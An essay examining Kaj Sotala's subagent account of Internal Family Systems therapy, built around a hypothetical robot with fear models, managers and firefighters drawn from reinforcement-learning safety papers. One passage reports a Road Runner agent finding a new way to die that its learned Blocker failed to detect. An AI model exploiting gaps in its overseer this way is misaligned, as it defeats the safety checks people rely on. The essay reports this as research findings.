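# Internal Family Systems as a Subagent Model in Kaj Sotala's Sequence

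## What Internal Family Systems claims and why Sotala tried to explain it

Internal Family Systems (IFS) is a school of psychotherapy that the American family therapist Richard Schwartz began to develop in the early 1980s. It treats the mind as a set of "parts", which are subpersonalities with their own feelings, beliefs and roles, plus a calm and compassionate state that Schwartz calls the Self. A client turns attention inward, holds something like a conversation with the parts, and tries to free them from roles they took on after painful events. Some people also practise IFS alone or with a friend.

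In two 2019 posts, Kaj Sotala, who writes about minds and rationality on the discussion site LessWrong, tried to explain IFS in terms of machine learning and neuroscience. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (26 January) describes an imaginary robot whose ways of avoiding danger come to resemble Schwartz's parts. *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* (2 March) discusses how people come to mistake a passing thought or emotion for a fact about the world. The posts are the third and fourth in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a sequence that has since grown to 22 entries.

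Sotala's sequence addresses more than psychotherapy. The *Sequence introduction* criticizes the habit of modelling a person as a single agent who has beliefs and goals and acts on the beliefs to reach the goals. Sotala calls this a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to affect the outcome. The single-agent model leaks, for example, when a person wants to finish a job application but can't bring herself to open the file for a month. Sotala thought that much writing on LessWrong, including the site's founding essays, had attributed such failures to cognitive biases because it assumed a single agent from the start. He wanted a more detailed model, and IFS was one of the places he looked for it.

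Sotala makes a modest claim for IFS. In the first post, he gives reasons why something like it could be true and could work, but he adds, "It's not really an argument that IFS is correct." He had twice read the Wikipedia article on IFS and dismissed IFS as nonsense. Then in 2018, at a training run by the Center for Applied Rationality, he learned Internal Double Crux, a technique for staging a dialogue between two conflicting sides of oneself. When he and his friends tried it on emotional problems, they ran into things that the technique didn't cover and that reminded him of what IFS users had been describing. He read up on IFS and found that it predicted what he had seen and was powerful in his own life.

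That is a reason to take an interest, but it isn't a strong test, because Sotala matched the theory to his observations afterwards and already had a rough idea of what IFS users reported. He also notes that there was little peer-reviewed evidence. An argument that a mechanism is possible can remove a reason for dismissing IFS, but it can't show that human brains use that mechanism, because others might produce the same behaviour.

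### Parts and the Self

Schwartz trained in family therapy, which traced a patient's symptoms to relations between family members and paid little attention to the patient's inner life. He told Kseib (2021), in the interview *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, how he and his colleagues set out to prove the approach on 30 bulimic adolescents and their families. He was certain of great results but didn't get them. Out of frustration, he began asking the patients what kept them in the same cycles, and they described parts of themselves. If anything bad happened in the family, they said, a part would attack them and call them names. At first he feared that they had multiple personality disorder. Then he started asking about the parts as he would about a family, looking for sequences and patterns, and came to think of them as children pushed into bad behaviour by the dynamics of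 an internal family.

*Introduction to the Internal Family Systems Model* (Schwartz, 2001) describes an early case that shows how the method took shape. A client Schwartz calls Diane had a pessimistic inner voice that kept telling her she was hopeless. He had her ask the voice why. She reported that it wanted to keep her from taking risks and getting hurt. Diane was too angry to care, and Schwartz guessed that the anger belonged to another part, which pushed her to achieve and constantly fought the pessimist. He had her ask the angry part to "step back". Her anger disappeared at once, and she calmly said she was grateful to the pessimist and sorry it had to work so hard.

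Schwartz says he learned all this from his clients. *Other Experiential Approaches Similar to Psychodrama*, a survey of related therapies, adds two influences: Fritz Perls, whose clients spoke to an empty chair as if someone sat in it, and the family therapist Virginia Satir. When clients start talking about parts unprompted, that is some evidence that people find it natural to describe inner conflict this way, but much weaker evidence about how the mind is organised. Diane's pessimist answered only when a therapist invited her to question it, and a cooperative person with a good imagination might well come up with an answer however their mind was organised.

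The finished model has three roles for troubled parts. Sotala illustrates them with a person who has been romantically rejected in the past. An exile holds the memory and pain of those rejections and is stuck in the time when they happened. If something triggers it, the pain floods the mind. A manager works to prevent this, for instance by keeping the person from approaching anyone they might want to date. Schwartz's own examples of managers would also fit this person. One keeps other people at a distance, and another won't let the person leave the house without looking perfect. A firefighter acts once the exile has been triggered, for instance by getting the person to drink to numb the pain after they ask someone out and are turned down.

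Managers and firefighters both exist to keep the exile's pain away, and some writers call both protectors. They can still conflict. Schwartz told Kseib that a firefighter doesn't care what it does to the person's body or relationships, and a night of heavy drinking is the sort of loss of control that a manager tries to prevent. According to Sotala, even a fairly minor childhood upset can create an exile if the child felt unable to handle it.

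Schwartz believes that people are born with their parts, that the parts start out useful, and that none of these roles is what a part really is. The Center for Self Leadership, his own organisation, states in its outline of the model that "parts are not created by the experiences." Instead, trauma loads a part with what IFS calls burdens, which are extreme beliefs and emotions such as worthlessness or terror, and forces it into an extreme role. IFS therefore considers no part bad and doesn't try to get rid of any. After therapy, a part that has spent years producing explosive rage might help the person stand up for themselves in a healthy way.

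The Self is a different kind of thing. When Schwartz asked clients in Diane's calm state which part was now speaking, they told him that it wasn't a part like the others, it was who they really were. He lists its qualities as curiosity, compassion, calmness, confidence, courage, clarity, creativity and connectedness, and holds that everyone has it and that nothing can damage it. (When he listed the eight for Kseib, "commitment" and "caring" had replaced confidence and connectedness. The set looks more like a memory aid than the result of a measurement.)

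Schwartz argues that the Self is inborn. Some of the clients who showed these qualities had suffered abuse every day as children, and some had never had anyone comfort them. He reasons that they couldn't have absorbed compassion from the people who raised them, so they must have had it all along. This conclusion is hasty, since children also learn from teachers, friends, books and, later, therapists. Schwartz acknowledges that people who work with attachment theory, which traces such inner resources to early relationships, reject his claim.

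There is also a problem with how IFS therapists identify the Self. If a client feels hostile or afraid, the therapist concludes that a part is still present and asks it to step back. The therapist concludes that the client has reached the Self only when the client reports calm and curiosity. The Center for Self Leadership lists mistaking a part for the Self as a common error among therapists. Under this rule, no session could reveal a cruel or bored Self. Sessions can still show whether people reach the calm state, how easily they reach it, and whether it helps them.

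### What happens in a session

A session begins with finding a part. The client picks a troublesome feeling or habit and notices how it shows up, which may be as a thought, an image, a voice or a bodily sensation. Schwartz describes doing this with his own fear of public speaking. He focused on a knot in his gut, asked it what it was so afraid of, and waited. The answer came more as a series of thoughts than as a voice. The thoughts were about failing and being embarrassed again, and scenes of humiliation at school followed.

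The next step is unblending. A person is blended with a part when they experience its thoughts and feelings as their own, or simply as how things are. To unblend is to experience them as coming from a part. The client can picture the part as a figure some distance away, or draw it. The therapist also checks whether other parts have blended with the client, mostly by asking how the client feels toward the first one. Schwartz's client Ted hated his inner critic. Schwartz treated the hatred as a second part and had Ted ask it to separate from him. When asked again how he felt about the critic, Ted said he wondered why it needed to treat him this way. The critic had looked like a huge, menacing version of his father, but now it looked smaller and younger.

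With that much distance, the client can work with the protectors, which IFS requires before anyone approaches an exile. The client thanks a protector for its work, finds out what it is protecting and what it fears would happen if it let go, and asks its permission to go further. The protector may want some control over the pace. The therapist doesn't tell it to stop. The person who fears rejection would therefore work with the parts behind the drinking and the reluctance to ask anyone out before turning to the old memories.

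Once the protectors consent, the client asks the exile to show what happened and how bad it was. IFS calls this witnessing, and it continues until the part feels that the client has understood. Being understood isn't enough, because the exile is still living in the past. The client then imagines returning to the scene and giving the child what it needed at the time, which might mean talking to the parents on its behalf or facing down a bully, before bringing the part into the present.

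Until then, the exile is usually unwilling to give up its burden, the beliefs and feelings it took on in that scene. Once the exile is unburdened, the client goes back to the protector, which can now see that the exile no longer needs guarding, and asks what it would like to do instead. Schwartz says the protector often chooses the opposite of its old job.

### Why Sotala balked

Sotala lists four things that put him off when he first read about IFS. One was the idea that part of the mind splits away to protect the rest from damage. A traumatic event reaches the brain as sensory information and leaves the tissue intact. He didn't see why evolution would produce minds that break under such an event and then have to spend effort suppressing the broken piece, when it would be simpler never to be damaged.

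Sotala eventually concludes, using the robot example, that an exile is a memory of danger that the mind stores separately to avoid losing it. This changes the theory, because Schwartz holds that the part exists from birth and the event only burdens it, while in Sotala's version the event creates the exile. Support for one account therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to the other.

He also found nothing in himself that resembled characters he could talk to. He says his parts still feel like "bodily sensations and shards of desire", but that IFS works for him anyway. Schwartz told Kseib that some circles still find the idea of little inner beings very hard to accept. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, a paper on treating post-traumatic stress disorder, defines parts more drily as "multiple self-organizing patterns" that appear as emotions, thoughts, sensations and behaviour.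 Sotala could have accepted that wording far more easily than Schwartz's "inner personalities".

Sotala also couldn't see how talking to yourself would fix a trauma or a deeply ingrained habit, since you presumably can't tell yourself anything you don't already know.

The idea of a "true Self" bothered Sotala most and was his most frequent reason for deciding that IFS wasn't worth his time. He accepted the idea of a mind made of many subagents, his word for mental processes that one can usefully describe as having aims. But if the mind consists entirely of subagents, there is no reason to call any one of them the true self. He eventually treated the Self as a state of the whole system that appears when no subagent dominates.

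### The workspace and the thermostat

Sotala answered these objections by using the global workspace theory of consciousness to explain how separate processes could share one mind. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed a version tied to particular networks in the brain. Dehaene's central claim, as quoted in a BrainFacts review of his book *Consciousness and the Brain*, is that "consciousness is global information broadcasting within the cortex". Sotala had summarised that book in the post just before the one on IFS.

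On this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work at the same time, mostly outside consciousness. They share a workspace of very limited capacity, which in Sotala's summary holds one chunk of information at a time. He calls this content a mental object, and it might be a perception, a fear, or an intention to make breakfast. When a system gets a mental object into the workspace, the others receive it and coordinate their processing around it. Suppose a memory of being turned down enters the workspace. The language systems can now put it into words, and the planning systems can take it into account when the person considers making a phone call. While the memory is in the workspace, it keeps everything else out. Sotala's model depends on this scarcity, because it gives the subagents something to compete for.

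Not all consciousness researchers accept the theory. *Hakwan Lau, In Consciousness We Trust*, a review of Lau's book, describes a field split between global theorists like Baars and Dehaene and local theorists, who hold that certain activity in the brain's sensory areas is enough for conscious perception. Sotala's account of IFS could probably still work if the local theorists are right. It needs some bottleneck through which competing processes affect thought and action, but whether passing through it makes an experience conscious matters less.

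He also borrowed a definition of an agent from another writer's essay on subagents. An agent has values, a world-model, and a search process that uses both to select actions. Each of these can be almost trivial. The world-model may consist of only the current sensory input, and the search process may be a lookup table that pairs each input with an action, with the values built into the table.

A thermostat is therefore literally an agent under this definition. Its value is the target temperature, its world-model is the current reading, and its search process is the rule that turns the heating on below the target and off above it. Critics later asked whether such a minimal definition explains anything about people, but it does show how little Sotala is claiming when he calls a part a subagent. A process that detects signs of possible rejection and steers the person away from them would qualify,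 even if nobody could talk to it.

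## Sotala's robot: how protective parts could arise from learning

Sotala's case for IFS begins with a robot that has to learn by trial and error in the real world, where some errors would wreck it. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, he adds safety devices one after another, each for an ordinary engineering reason, until the robot has counterparts to exiles, managers and firefighters. Two of the devices come from machine-learning papers, but Sotala altered both, and some of his changes affect how much the papers support his case.

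### A memory for danger

The robot uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network gradually learns which actions bring reward. Such an agent can learn to avoid a disaster and then forget about it, because once it avoids the disaster, its further training contains hardly any examples of it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) showed this with a toy game. The player stands on a hill, earns more reward the higher it climbs, and dies if it goes over the edge. A standard agent soon learned to stay away from the edge, but with more training it came to always move uphill and went over again.

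Their remedy was to keep the dangers in a separate store. When the agent meets a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of each and learns to estimate F(s), the probability that state s will soon lead to catastrophe. The researchers then subtract a penalty from the value that the agent learns to assign to an action:

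target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state the action leads to, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ there, and λ is the weight given to fear. On the hill, with λ at 40 and a danger zone five steps deep, the agents stopped dying within 14 runs.

Lipton and colleagues found that retraining the standard agent more often on stored catastrophes did not improve its performance. The agent needed a warning some steps ahead, and the number of steps mattered. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, some runs went badly because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers then widened the danger zone to 20 steps.

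Sotala keeps the permanent store and the fear model, but he objects that nobody can label in advance everything that might destroy a household robot. He therefore gives the robot sensors for physical damage and low battery. These "distress" systems send a negative signal into the global workspace, and above a certain level of distress the robot stops everything else to escape. The robot saves the situation and the ones leading up to it, then replays the memory to train a fear model. After the robot burns itself on a stove, the saved danger states might include being about to touch the stove or, if the designers are very cautious, merely seeing it.

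The robot's damage sensor is less of a departure from the original experiments than Sotala makes it sound. The agent in those experiments only needed to recognise a catastrophe after it happened, such as losing a life in an Atari game, and a damage sensor does the same job. His bigger change is to fear, which Lipton and colleagues treat as a number that adjusts one agent's learning. In the robot, fear is a message that enters the workspace while the robot acts or plans, and competes with everything else there. This turns a penalty into a subagent, and we can't tell from the experiments whether that is a good idea.

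Sotala also leaves out the safe buffer, so his fear model trains only on danger and has no examples of safe situations. The model is a simple associative learner, which he compares to Little Albert, the baby in a famous experiment. A researcher made a frightening noise whenever Albert saw a laboratory rat, and Albert came to fear furry things in general. The lack of safe examples may be one reason Sotala would end up with what he jokingly calls a "stove-phobic robot".

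Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, deliberately produced this kind of overcaution. They trained a fear module on 38 short examples of approaching a fatal spot, and varied how closely a situation had to resemble the examples before the agent incurred a penalty. They report that a low threshold made the agent extremely risk-averse, and they liken this to generalised anxiety disorder. However, episodes, which were capped at 150 steps, lasted longest with the middle threshold, averaging 135 steps, compared with 129 for the low threshold and 108 for the high one. All the agents reached the goal rarely, if at all. I would want a larger experiment before drawing conclusions about anxious people.

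### Managers and firefighters

A fear model may still react too late. Sotala imagines activists against technological unemployment who hunt the robot down. The robot can learn to recognise the signs they wear, but by the time it sees one it is already in danger, so it would be safer to avoid their headquarters altogether. He therefore pairs each fear model with a manager. The manager learns which actions would eventually set off the fear, blocks them, and promotes alternatives.

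The idea comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). A human watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and stepped in whenever it was about to do something the researchers had defined as catastrophic. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and permanently took over the human's role, replacing each forbidden action with a safe one. This prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders and cut the death rate in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

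Saunders and colleagues found that Pong agents that received a huge penalty for catastrophes, but had no Blocker to stop them, never completely stopped causing them. They traced this to forgetting, since the agents attempted catastrophes less often only when further learning was switched off. This is a good argument for keeping a Blocker permanently, and a mind that keeps learning would have a similar reason to keep a manager active for years after the last accident.

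But Sotala's manager has a much harder job than the Blocker had. The experiments included only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, for instance by moving the Pong paddle up just before it entered a forbidden zone. The researchers point out that preventing a disaster whose cause lies hundreds of frames back takes far more understanding of the environment, and this is what a manager has to do. The manager also learns mainly from the fear model instead of from a person, so it inherits the fear model's mistakes.

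Sotala concedes that ordinary reinforcement learning could do without managers, given enough time. Another option is to have the fear model predict danger further ahead, as in the pole experiment, but then the danger zone includes more of ordinary life. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, an accurate fear model lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. If λ is 40 and the best policy spends one step in a hundred there, this bound allows a loss of 0.4. A cooking robot spends much more of its time than that near the stove, so the bound allows it an even larger loss.

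Once the fear model is active, a firefighter takes over and tries to get the robot out of danger. Sotala names no technical source for this component, but Lipton and colleagues mention a similar 2008 design by Alexander Hans and colleagues, in which one component identifies unsafe states and another steers away from them.

Two of the robot's subagents do not deal with danger. The default planner proposes whatever it predicts will bring the most reward, but it has few votes. The self-narrative agent observes the robot's intentions and actions, turns them into a story about a single agent ("I, Robby the Robot, made breakfast"), and saves the story for social use and later reasoning.

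### How the robot decides

Each subagent acts by sending mental objects to the workspace, and when several send the same object, they are voting for it. At every time step a lottery picks one object, and its chance is its share of the votes:

P(object) = votes for that object ÷ all votes

If an intention stays in the workspace for several steps, the motor system carries it out. The more strongly something activates a fear model, the more votes that model gets.

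Suppose the robot is standing near the stove. Sotala gives no vote counts, so these numbers are only an illustration. The planner puts 2 votes on cooking dinner, a curious subagent puts 3 on poking the stove to see whether it still burns, and a safety manager has 5 votes to place. The votes stay fixed, the draws are independent, and the robot does whichever option first comes up three times in a row. An option with chance p on each draw wins with a probability proportional to 1 ÷ (1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³).

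| What the manager backs | Cooks | Pokes the stove | Daydreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no manager) | 27% | 73% | – |
| Daydreaming | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| Cooking | 89% | 11% | – |

The manager can oppose poking only by voting for another object, and whichever object it picks, poking comes up in 30% of the draws. The choice matters because 7 votes on one object produce a run of three sooner than the same votes split over two. The contest then ends after about six draws on average instead of ten, which leaves less time for poking to get its own run.

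A manager that tries supporting different objects, and learns from how often the fear is triggered afterwards, will therefore learn to support the intention to cook. Sotala calls this an alliance, though neither the manager nor the planner needs any information about the other. The manager only needs to recognize the intention to cook, which has appeared in the workspace before. With the manager's support, the robot makes dinner far more often.

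The example also shows how much Sotala weakened the Blocker when he replaced its veto with votes. This manager holds half of the votes and places them as well as it can, but the robot still burns itself about one time in nine. Sotala's emergency rule, which suspends other priorities when distress is high enough, would prevent some of those burns. The weaker manager is worse engineering, but it may make the robot a better model of a person, because people sometimes do what they have every reason to avoid.

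### What the robot can't see in itself

The subagents have access only to what reaches the workspace. If a manager keeps the robot from cooking by voting for daydreams, only the daydreams appear there. The robot may seem mysteriously uninterested in a good idea, or keep forgetting it, and its self-narrative agent will record that the robot is sometimes forgetful.

Procrastination can arise in the same way. Say the fear has spread from touching the stove to standing near it, so that the manager now opposes cooking too. Even without the curious subagent, the planner's 2 votes against the manager's 5 get dinner cooked only about 9% of the time. The planner can try one strategy after another for getting the robot to cook, but it has no representation of the obstacle. Sotala returned to this in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), where he writes, "Akrasia is subagent disagreement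 about what to do." (Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement.)

That post also describes how protectors accumulate, with each new one solving a problem that the previous one left behind. Eric, an invented example, learns as a child that disagreeing with people is unsafe, and develops a protector that makes him say yes to everything. As an adult he promises too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. Some still reach him, and eventually a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not delivering. Sotala thinks most people manage tolerably well with such arrangements.

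Undetectable managers are convenient for a theory because they could explain any lapse. The model does at least imply that lapses should cluster around actions that lead toward something feared. A manager might be involved if a man forgets to call back a possible date but never forgets to call the plumber, whereas a man who forgets both may just be forgetful.

The self-narrative agent can't tell which subagent produced an intention, so as long as the robot behaves consistently, the simplest story is that there is a single "I". Sotala suggests that severe inner conflict makes this story hard to maintain, and that some people then begin to experience themselves as several parts. He quotes an essay by Kevin Simler about a radio programme that asked people to personify their addictions. One participant responded by calling the voice Stan. Sotala admits that his explanation is incomplete, because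 he has often had strong inner conflict without experiencing a character like Stan.

### When silencing the fear replaces escaping the danger

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. This can happen here because managers and firefighters learn from whether the fear model is active, not from whether the robot is in danger. The fear model also reacts to imagined scenes, because the robot's plans pass through the workspace too. A manager can therefore keep the fear model inactive by stopping the robot from even thinking about the activists' headquarters. This doesn't make the robot any safer, and the robot can no longer think clearly about how to avoid the place.

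Firefighters use a similar shortcut, filling the workspace with something engrossing. Sotala's robot flees the stove and gets stuck looking at pictures of beautiful naked robots. It then starts to fear that it will never get breakfast made, which triggers a second firefighter that has learned to subdue this fear with more pictures. Both firefighters now vote for the pictures. When the fear of the stove fades, the first firefighter switches off. The second can't hold back the fear about breakfast by itself, so the robot rushes off to make breakfast, which takes it back to the stove. A person can fall into a similar pattern by drinking after a rejection, and then drinking because of the drinking.

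The agent on the hill couldn't fail like this, since it didn't plan by imagining scenes. But Saunders and colleagues ran into a related problem. Their Road Runner agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker apparently didn't recognise the danger there, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Their agent exploited the Blocker's failure to detect a danger, whereas Sotala's protective parts exploit the same kind of failure in their own learned detectors.

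### From the robot back to people

The robot's managers and firefighters correspond to Schwartz's, and its stored memories and fear models correspond to exiles. Sotala isn't entirely consistent about how active an exile is. In the January post, it is an isolated block of memory. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, two months later, it also "wants" to be healed and sends painful memories into consciousness to get attention. Nothing in the robot would produce that wish, because its fear models do nothing except send out distress when they detect a match with past danger.

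The robot's protectors also have a different purpose, which is to keep it out of danger rather than to hold back an exile's pain. They suppress fear for its own sake only when the design malfunctions. This helps explain why a memory that exists as a warning would be kept out of consciousness. Sotala can answer that managers learn to block whatever activates the fear, including the memory itself.

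Sotala and Schwartz also differ on where parts come from. A robot that had never been hurt would have a planner, a narrator and distress sensors, but no fear models or accompanying managers. Schwartz considers parts inborn, but he told Kseib that some are "dormant" at first. This makes the disagreement hard to settle by observation, because if a protector first appears after a trauma, Sotala can call it new and Schwartz can call it a dormant part that has become active.

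What protectors do after therapy might be more informative. Schwartz says they often take up a job opposite to their old one. But if the robot discards a danger memory, its manager has nothing left to predict, and the design gives it no reason to take up any new job. (Sotala's later remark that protectors can "relax and take a less extreme role" sounds closer to Schwartz's account than to the robot design.) As with Diane's pessimist, though, a protector's answer may be partly shaped by the therapist's question.

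Sotala explains why exiles seem stuck in the past by making the robot's store of dangers permanent, but a memory for danger can work without being permanent. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a memory that holds only the unsafe states its previous policy encountered, and added a correction that reduces the agent's extra caution when it overestimates a danger. The agent violated its safety limits less often than agents using earlier methods. Evolution may not have found this solution, but a designer can build a cautious robot without giving it exiles.

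Sotala's robot is a thought experiment in which he specifies the manager and firefighter roles in advance. Learning then determines what each one watches for, and could also produce the alliances and evasions. The thought experiment makes it plausible that a machine with these roles would behave in ways IFS therapists would recognise, but not that brains contain these roles.

Engineers have since combined fear and intervention in working systems. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving agent that computes a fear signal from the predicted risk of a safety violation and its own uncertainty. An expert controller takes over when fear passes a threshold, which is lower in unfamiliar situations, and the agent learns from what the controller does. This reduced safety violations in tests that included simulated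 driving and a real mobile robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a separate intervention agent that learns when to take over from a robot's main policy, what to do instead, and when to hand control back. Such systems make Sotala's components more credible, but they work with one alarm or one intervening agent, without adding a new protector for every bad experience.

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala draws evidence about brains from a model by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others. Different brain systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. This resembles the robot's voting, except that a strong bid inhibits its rivals until one action dominates, whereas the robot's lottery would leave each rival its share of the chances. The bidders in Sotala's example are also general systems, for hunger and for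 threat. Under this model, a fear of rejection could influence what someone does, but the model doesn't imply that being rejected adds a new bidder to the brain.

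## Blending and the Self: the proposed mechanism and the clinical evidence

The robot's subagents compete to put mental objects into the workspace, so the design assumes a sequence of conscious contents. The psychologist Susan Blackmore denies this. In *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*, Sotala quotes at length from her paper "There is no stream of consciousness" and bases his explanation of blending on his answer to it.

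### Being aware without knowing it later

Blackmore had her students ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" as often as they could every day. They found this unexpectedly hard to do and to remember to do. They always seemed to be conscious when they asked, but they became less and less sure that they had been conscious a moment before. After practice, they said that asking the question made them more conscious and that they could stay that way for a minute or two. Blackmore concludes that nothing in the brain is either in or out of consciousness. In her view, when someone asks, the brain makes up a story about what was in the stream of consciousness a moment ago, along with a self who was experiencing it. She thinks there is no stream the rest of the time, and that people don't notice its absence.

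Blackmore also cites change blindness. People can miss major changes to a picture if they aren't looking at the exact spot when it changes. She takes this as evidence that people don't build up a detailed mental image of their surroundings and then experience it.

Sotala agrees that the students construct their answers on the spot. But he thinks experiments have established that something in the brain holds about one mental object at a time, and that a person can be aware of something without being aware of having been aware of it. Suppose these contents pass through the robot's workspace:

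1. It is raining outside.
2. The battery is low.
3. There are protesters outside.
4. The battery is low.
5. The battery is now charging.

At time 1, the robot is aware of the rain, and all its subsystems receive the news. At no later time is it aware that it had been thinking about rain, and unless some subagent happened to save the thought, it is gone. But a subagent that keeps track of the workspace might add another item:

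6. At time 1, there was a thought that it is raining outside.

Sotala calls this sixth item a moment of introspective awareness, a term he takes from the meditation manual *The Mind Illuminated*. It is a mental object that represents an earlier mental state as a mental state, and it can affect what the system does next. When Sotala began checking on his walks what had been in his mind a second earlier, he found many thoughts that he would normally have forgotten by the time he got home. Much of this was useless rumination, and he thinks his frustration with it helped him ruminate less.

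On this account, when a student first asks "Was I conscious just now?", a subagent searches memory without a clear idea of what to look for. Its only example of consciousness is the present moment, which is unusually introspective, so the ordinary moments before it don't match well. With practice, the subagent learns to find more resemblances, and the student reports longer stretches of consciousness.

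The exercise can't show whether Blackmore or Sotala is right, because a stream that left no memory and a stream that never existed look the same to someone who checks afterwards. Change blindness doesn't settle it either. Sotala suggests that people saw the old detail and were aware of it, but kept no memory to compare with the new one. That could be true of someone who looked at the spot twice, but not of someone who never looked at it. Still, his account of blending requires only a difference between having a thought and representing it as a thought, not a full theory of consciousness, and the students' trouble with the exercise is some evidence for that difference.

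### From "it is raining" to "a sensor reports rain"

If the workspace contains "It is raining outside", the other subagents treat the rain as a fact. If it contains "Sensor 62 is reporting that it is raining outside", they can take the sensor's reliability into account. In Sotala's example, one subagent adds that sensor 62 is right 38% of the time, and another combines the two statements into a 38% chance of rain. Each subagent applies a rule to what it finds in the workspace. The first one responds to any mention of sensor 62, so a bare statement about the weather would not have activated it.

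The last step is a little too quick. If it rains one day in ten, and the sensor is right 38% of the time in wet and dry weather alike, then the chance of rain when the sensor reports it is only about 6%. Labelling a thought with its source lets the rest of the system use what it knows, but the result depends on how much it knows. The same should apply to emotions. "I am a bad person" can become "There was the thought that I am a bad person", but somebody still has to judge whether the thought is right. A woman who unblends from a well-founded fear of her new partner could end up worse off. Sotala allows for this, since he thinks blending with a subagent, and feeling angry or sad as a result, is sometimes the right response.

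He describes three grades of blending, illustrated here by someone angry with a friend. When fully blended, the person experiences "My friend is a horrible person" as a fact. When partly blended, they realise that the hostility may be unwarranted, but still use an angry tone and perhaps say things they shouldn't. Because the workspace holds one object at a time, a partly blended person presumably alternates between representing the anger as anger and letting the unmarked accusation reach the subagents that control speech. When the person is unblended, all or nearly all of these thoughts arrive marked as one subagent's opinion. The person knows that some part of them thinks badly of the friend, but the other subagents don't treat that judgement as proven.

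IFS therapists get a similar effect by having clients picture a part at a distance. Sotala thinks the picture wraps extra content around the feeling, so the client perceives the feeling through the wrapper instead of directly. He imagines the subagent's responses passing through the brain's visual system until "you see a talking fox or whatever". The fox is obviously someone else, and the client can respond to it with the same mental systems they use for talking to other people. In meditation, the wrapper is a moment of introspective awareness. People who train themselves to have more of these moments learn to recognise more of their thoughts as thoughts.

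The meditator's label is accurate, because there really was a thought, whereas the fox is invented and contains no information about where the anger came from. If picturing the fox still loosens the anger's hold, then people can unblend without an accurate idea of the source, and their success is poor evidence for the IFS claim that the source is a part.

In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026) distinguish IFS from meditation more sharply. People in mindfulness programmes observe each experience as it arises, without judging it. IFS clients also ask why it is there, and move from one part to the next as new reactions come up. Ally and colleagues think compassion comes from understanding why a part does what it does.

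### How an inner listener might help

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala raises his own doubt about whether talking to yourself can fix anything. His answer starts with what people often do without therapy, which is to talk to someone they trust or write about a painful event. This brings the memory into the workspace in detail, where many brain systems can evaluate it again. If they judge that the person could now handle such an event, or that it can't happen any more, the brain can stop storing the memory as a danger, and the person no longer has to avoid everything that resembles it.

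He thinks a sympathetic listener makes this more effective because traumas often involve shame. Someone whose parents called him lazy may still fear that others will think so too. If he tells a friend and the friend stays, that is evidence that the danger has passed. While he talks, his words come from the memory, so in a sense "your friend is talking directly to your exile".

Sotala suggests that IFS does the same thing inside one head. The subagents that respond sympathetically to a friend's troubles can also respond to an exile's memory when it appears in the person's own workspace. The person may already know everything relevant, but different subagents hold different pieces of it and can exchange them only through the workspace. For example, a subagent that holds a fear from a teenage rejection may never have received the information that several later partners were glad to be asked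 out. Unblending keeps the exile's pain separate from the sympathetic response, so the person can take in the memory without being overwhelmed by it.

This is a good answer for fears that began in helplessness, because an adult has abilities that the child lacked and can bring them to mind without help. It is less convincing for shame, because an inner listener's acceptance, unlike a friend's, is not new evidence about how other people react. Sotala also needs a mechanism for removing a memory that the robot's design made permanent. He later found a candidate in reconsolidation, the rewriting of an emotional memory after someone recalls it.

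### The Self as the state without overrides

Conflict between subagents can block this kind of healing. Suppose the robot tried to talk with the firefighter that sends it from the stove to its pictures. That could activate the robot's fear of never getting anything done, and the fear would fill the workspace until the robot gave up. The robot would first have to unblend from every subagent with strong opinions about the matter. IFS clients do this too, and when they can't find any more parts to unblend from, IFS considers them to be in Self.

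Sotala thinks the Self that remains is a state of the whole system in which no subagent has a disproportionate share of the votes. A protective subagent works as a "priority override" that stops the person from being calm and open because it predicts that this would be dangerous. Once the overrides are off, the mind returns to its calm, open default. He explains confidence the same way. He wondered why evolution hadn't made everyone confident, since confidence is attractive and people can fake it, and concluded that evolution had made confidence the default. When people act confidently, they discover that this is safer than they had thought, and the overrides gradually switch off.

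Schwartz thinks the Self survives trauma because parts split off to protect it. This is the idea that first put Sotala off IFS. Sotala thinks trauma only increases the number of situations that the mind doesn't consider safe.

Sotala's version explains some of the Self's qualities better than others. Calm follows almost by definition from the absence of alarm, and thinking is likely to be clearer without fear. For the rest, he appeals to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested in 1998 that positive emotions lead people to play, explore and savour one another's company. This builds skills, knowledge and friendships that may be useful later, so a mind that faces no threat has good reason to return to such a state. Fredrickson's idea accounts well for curiosity, and to some extent for a feeling of connection. It doesn't obviously account for compassion, which is a response to suffering,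 such as an exile's pain.

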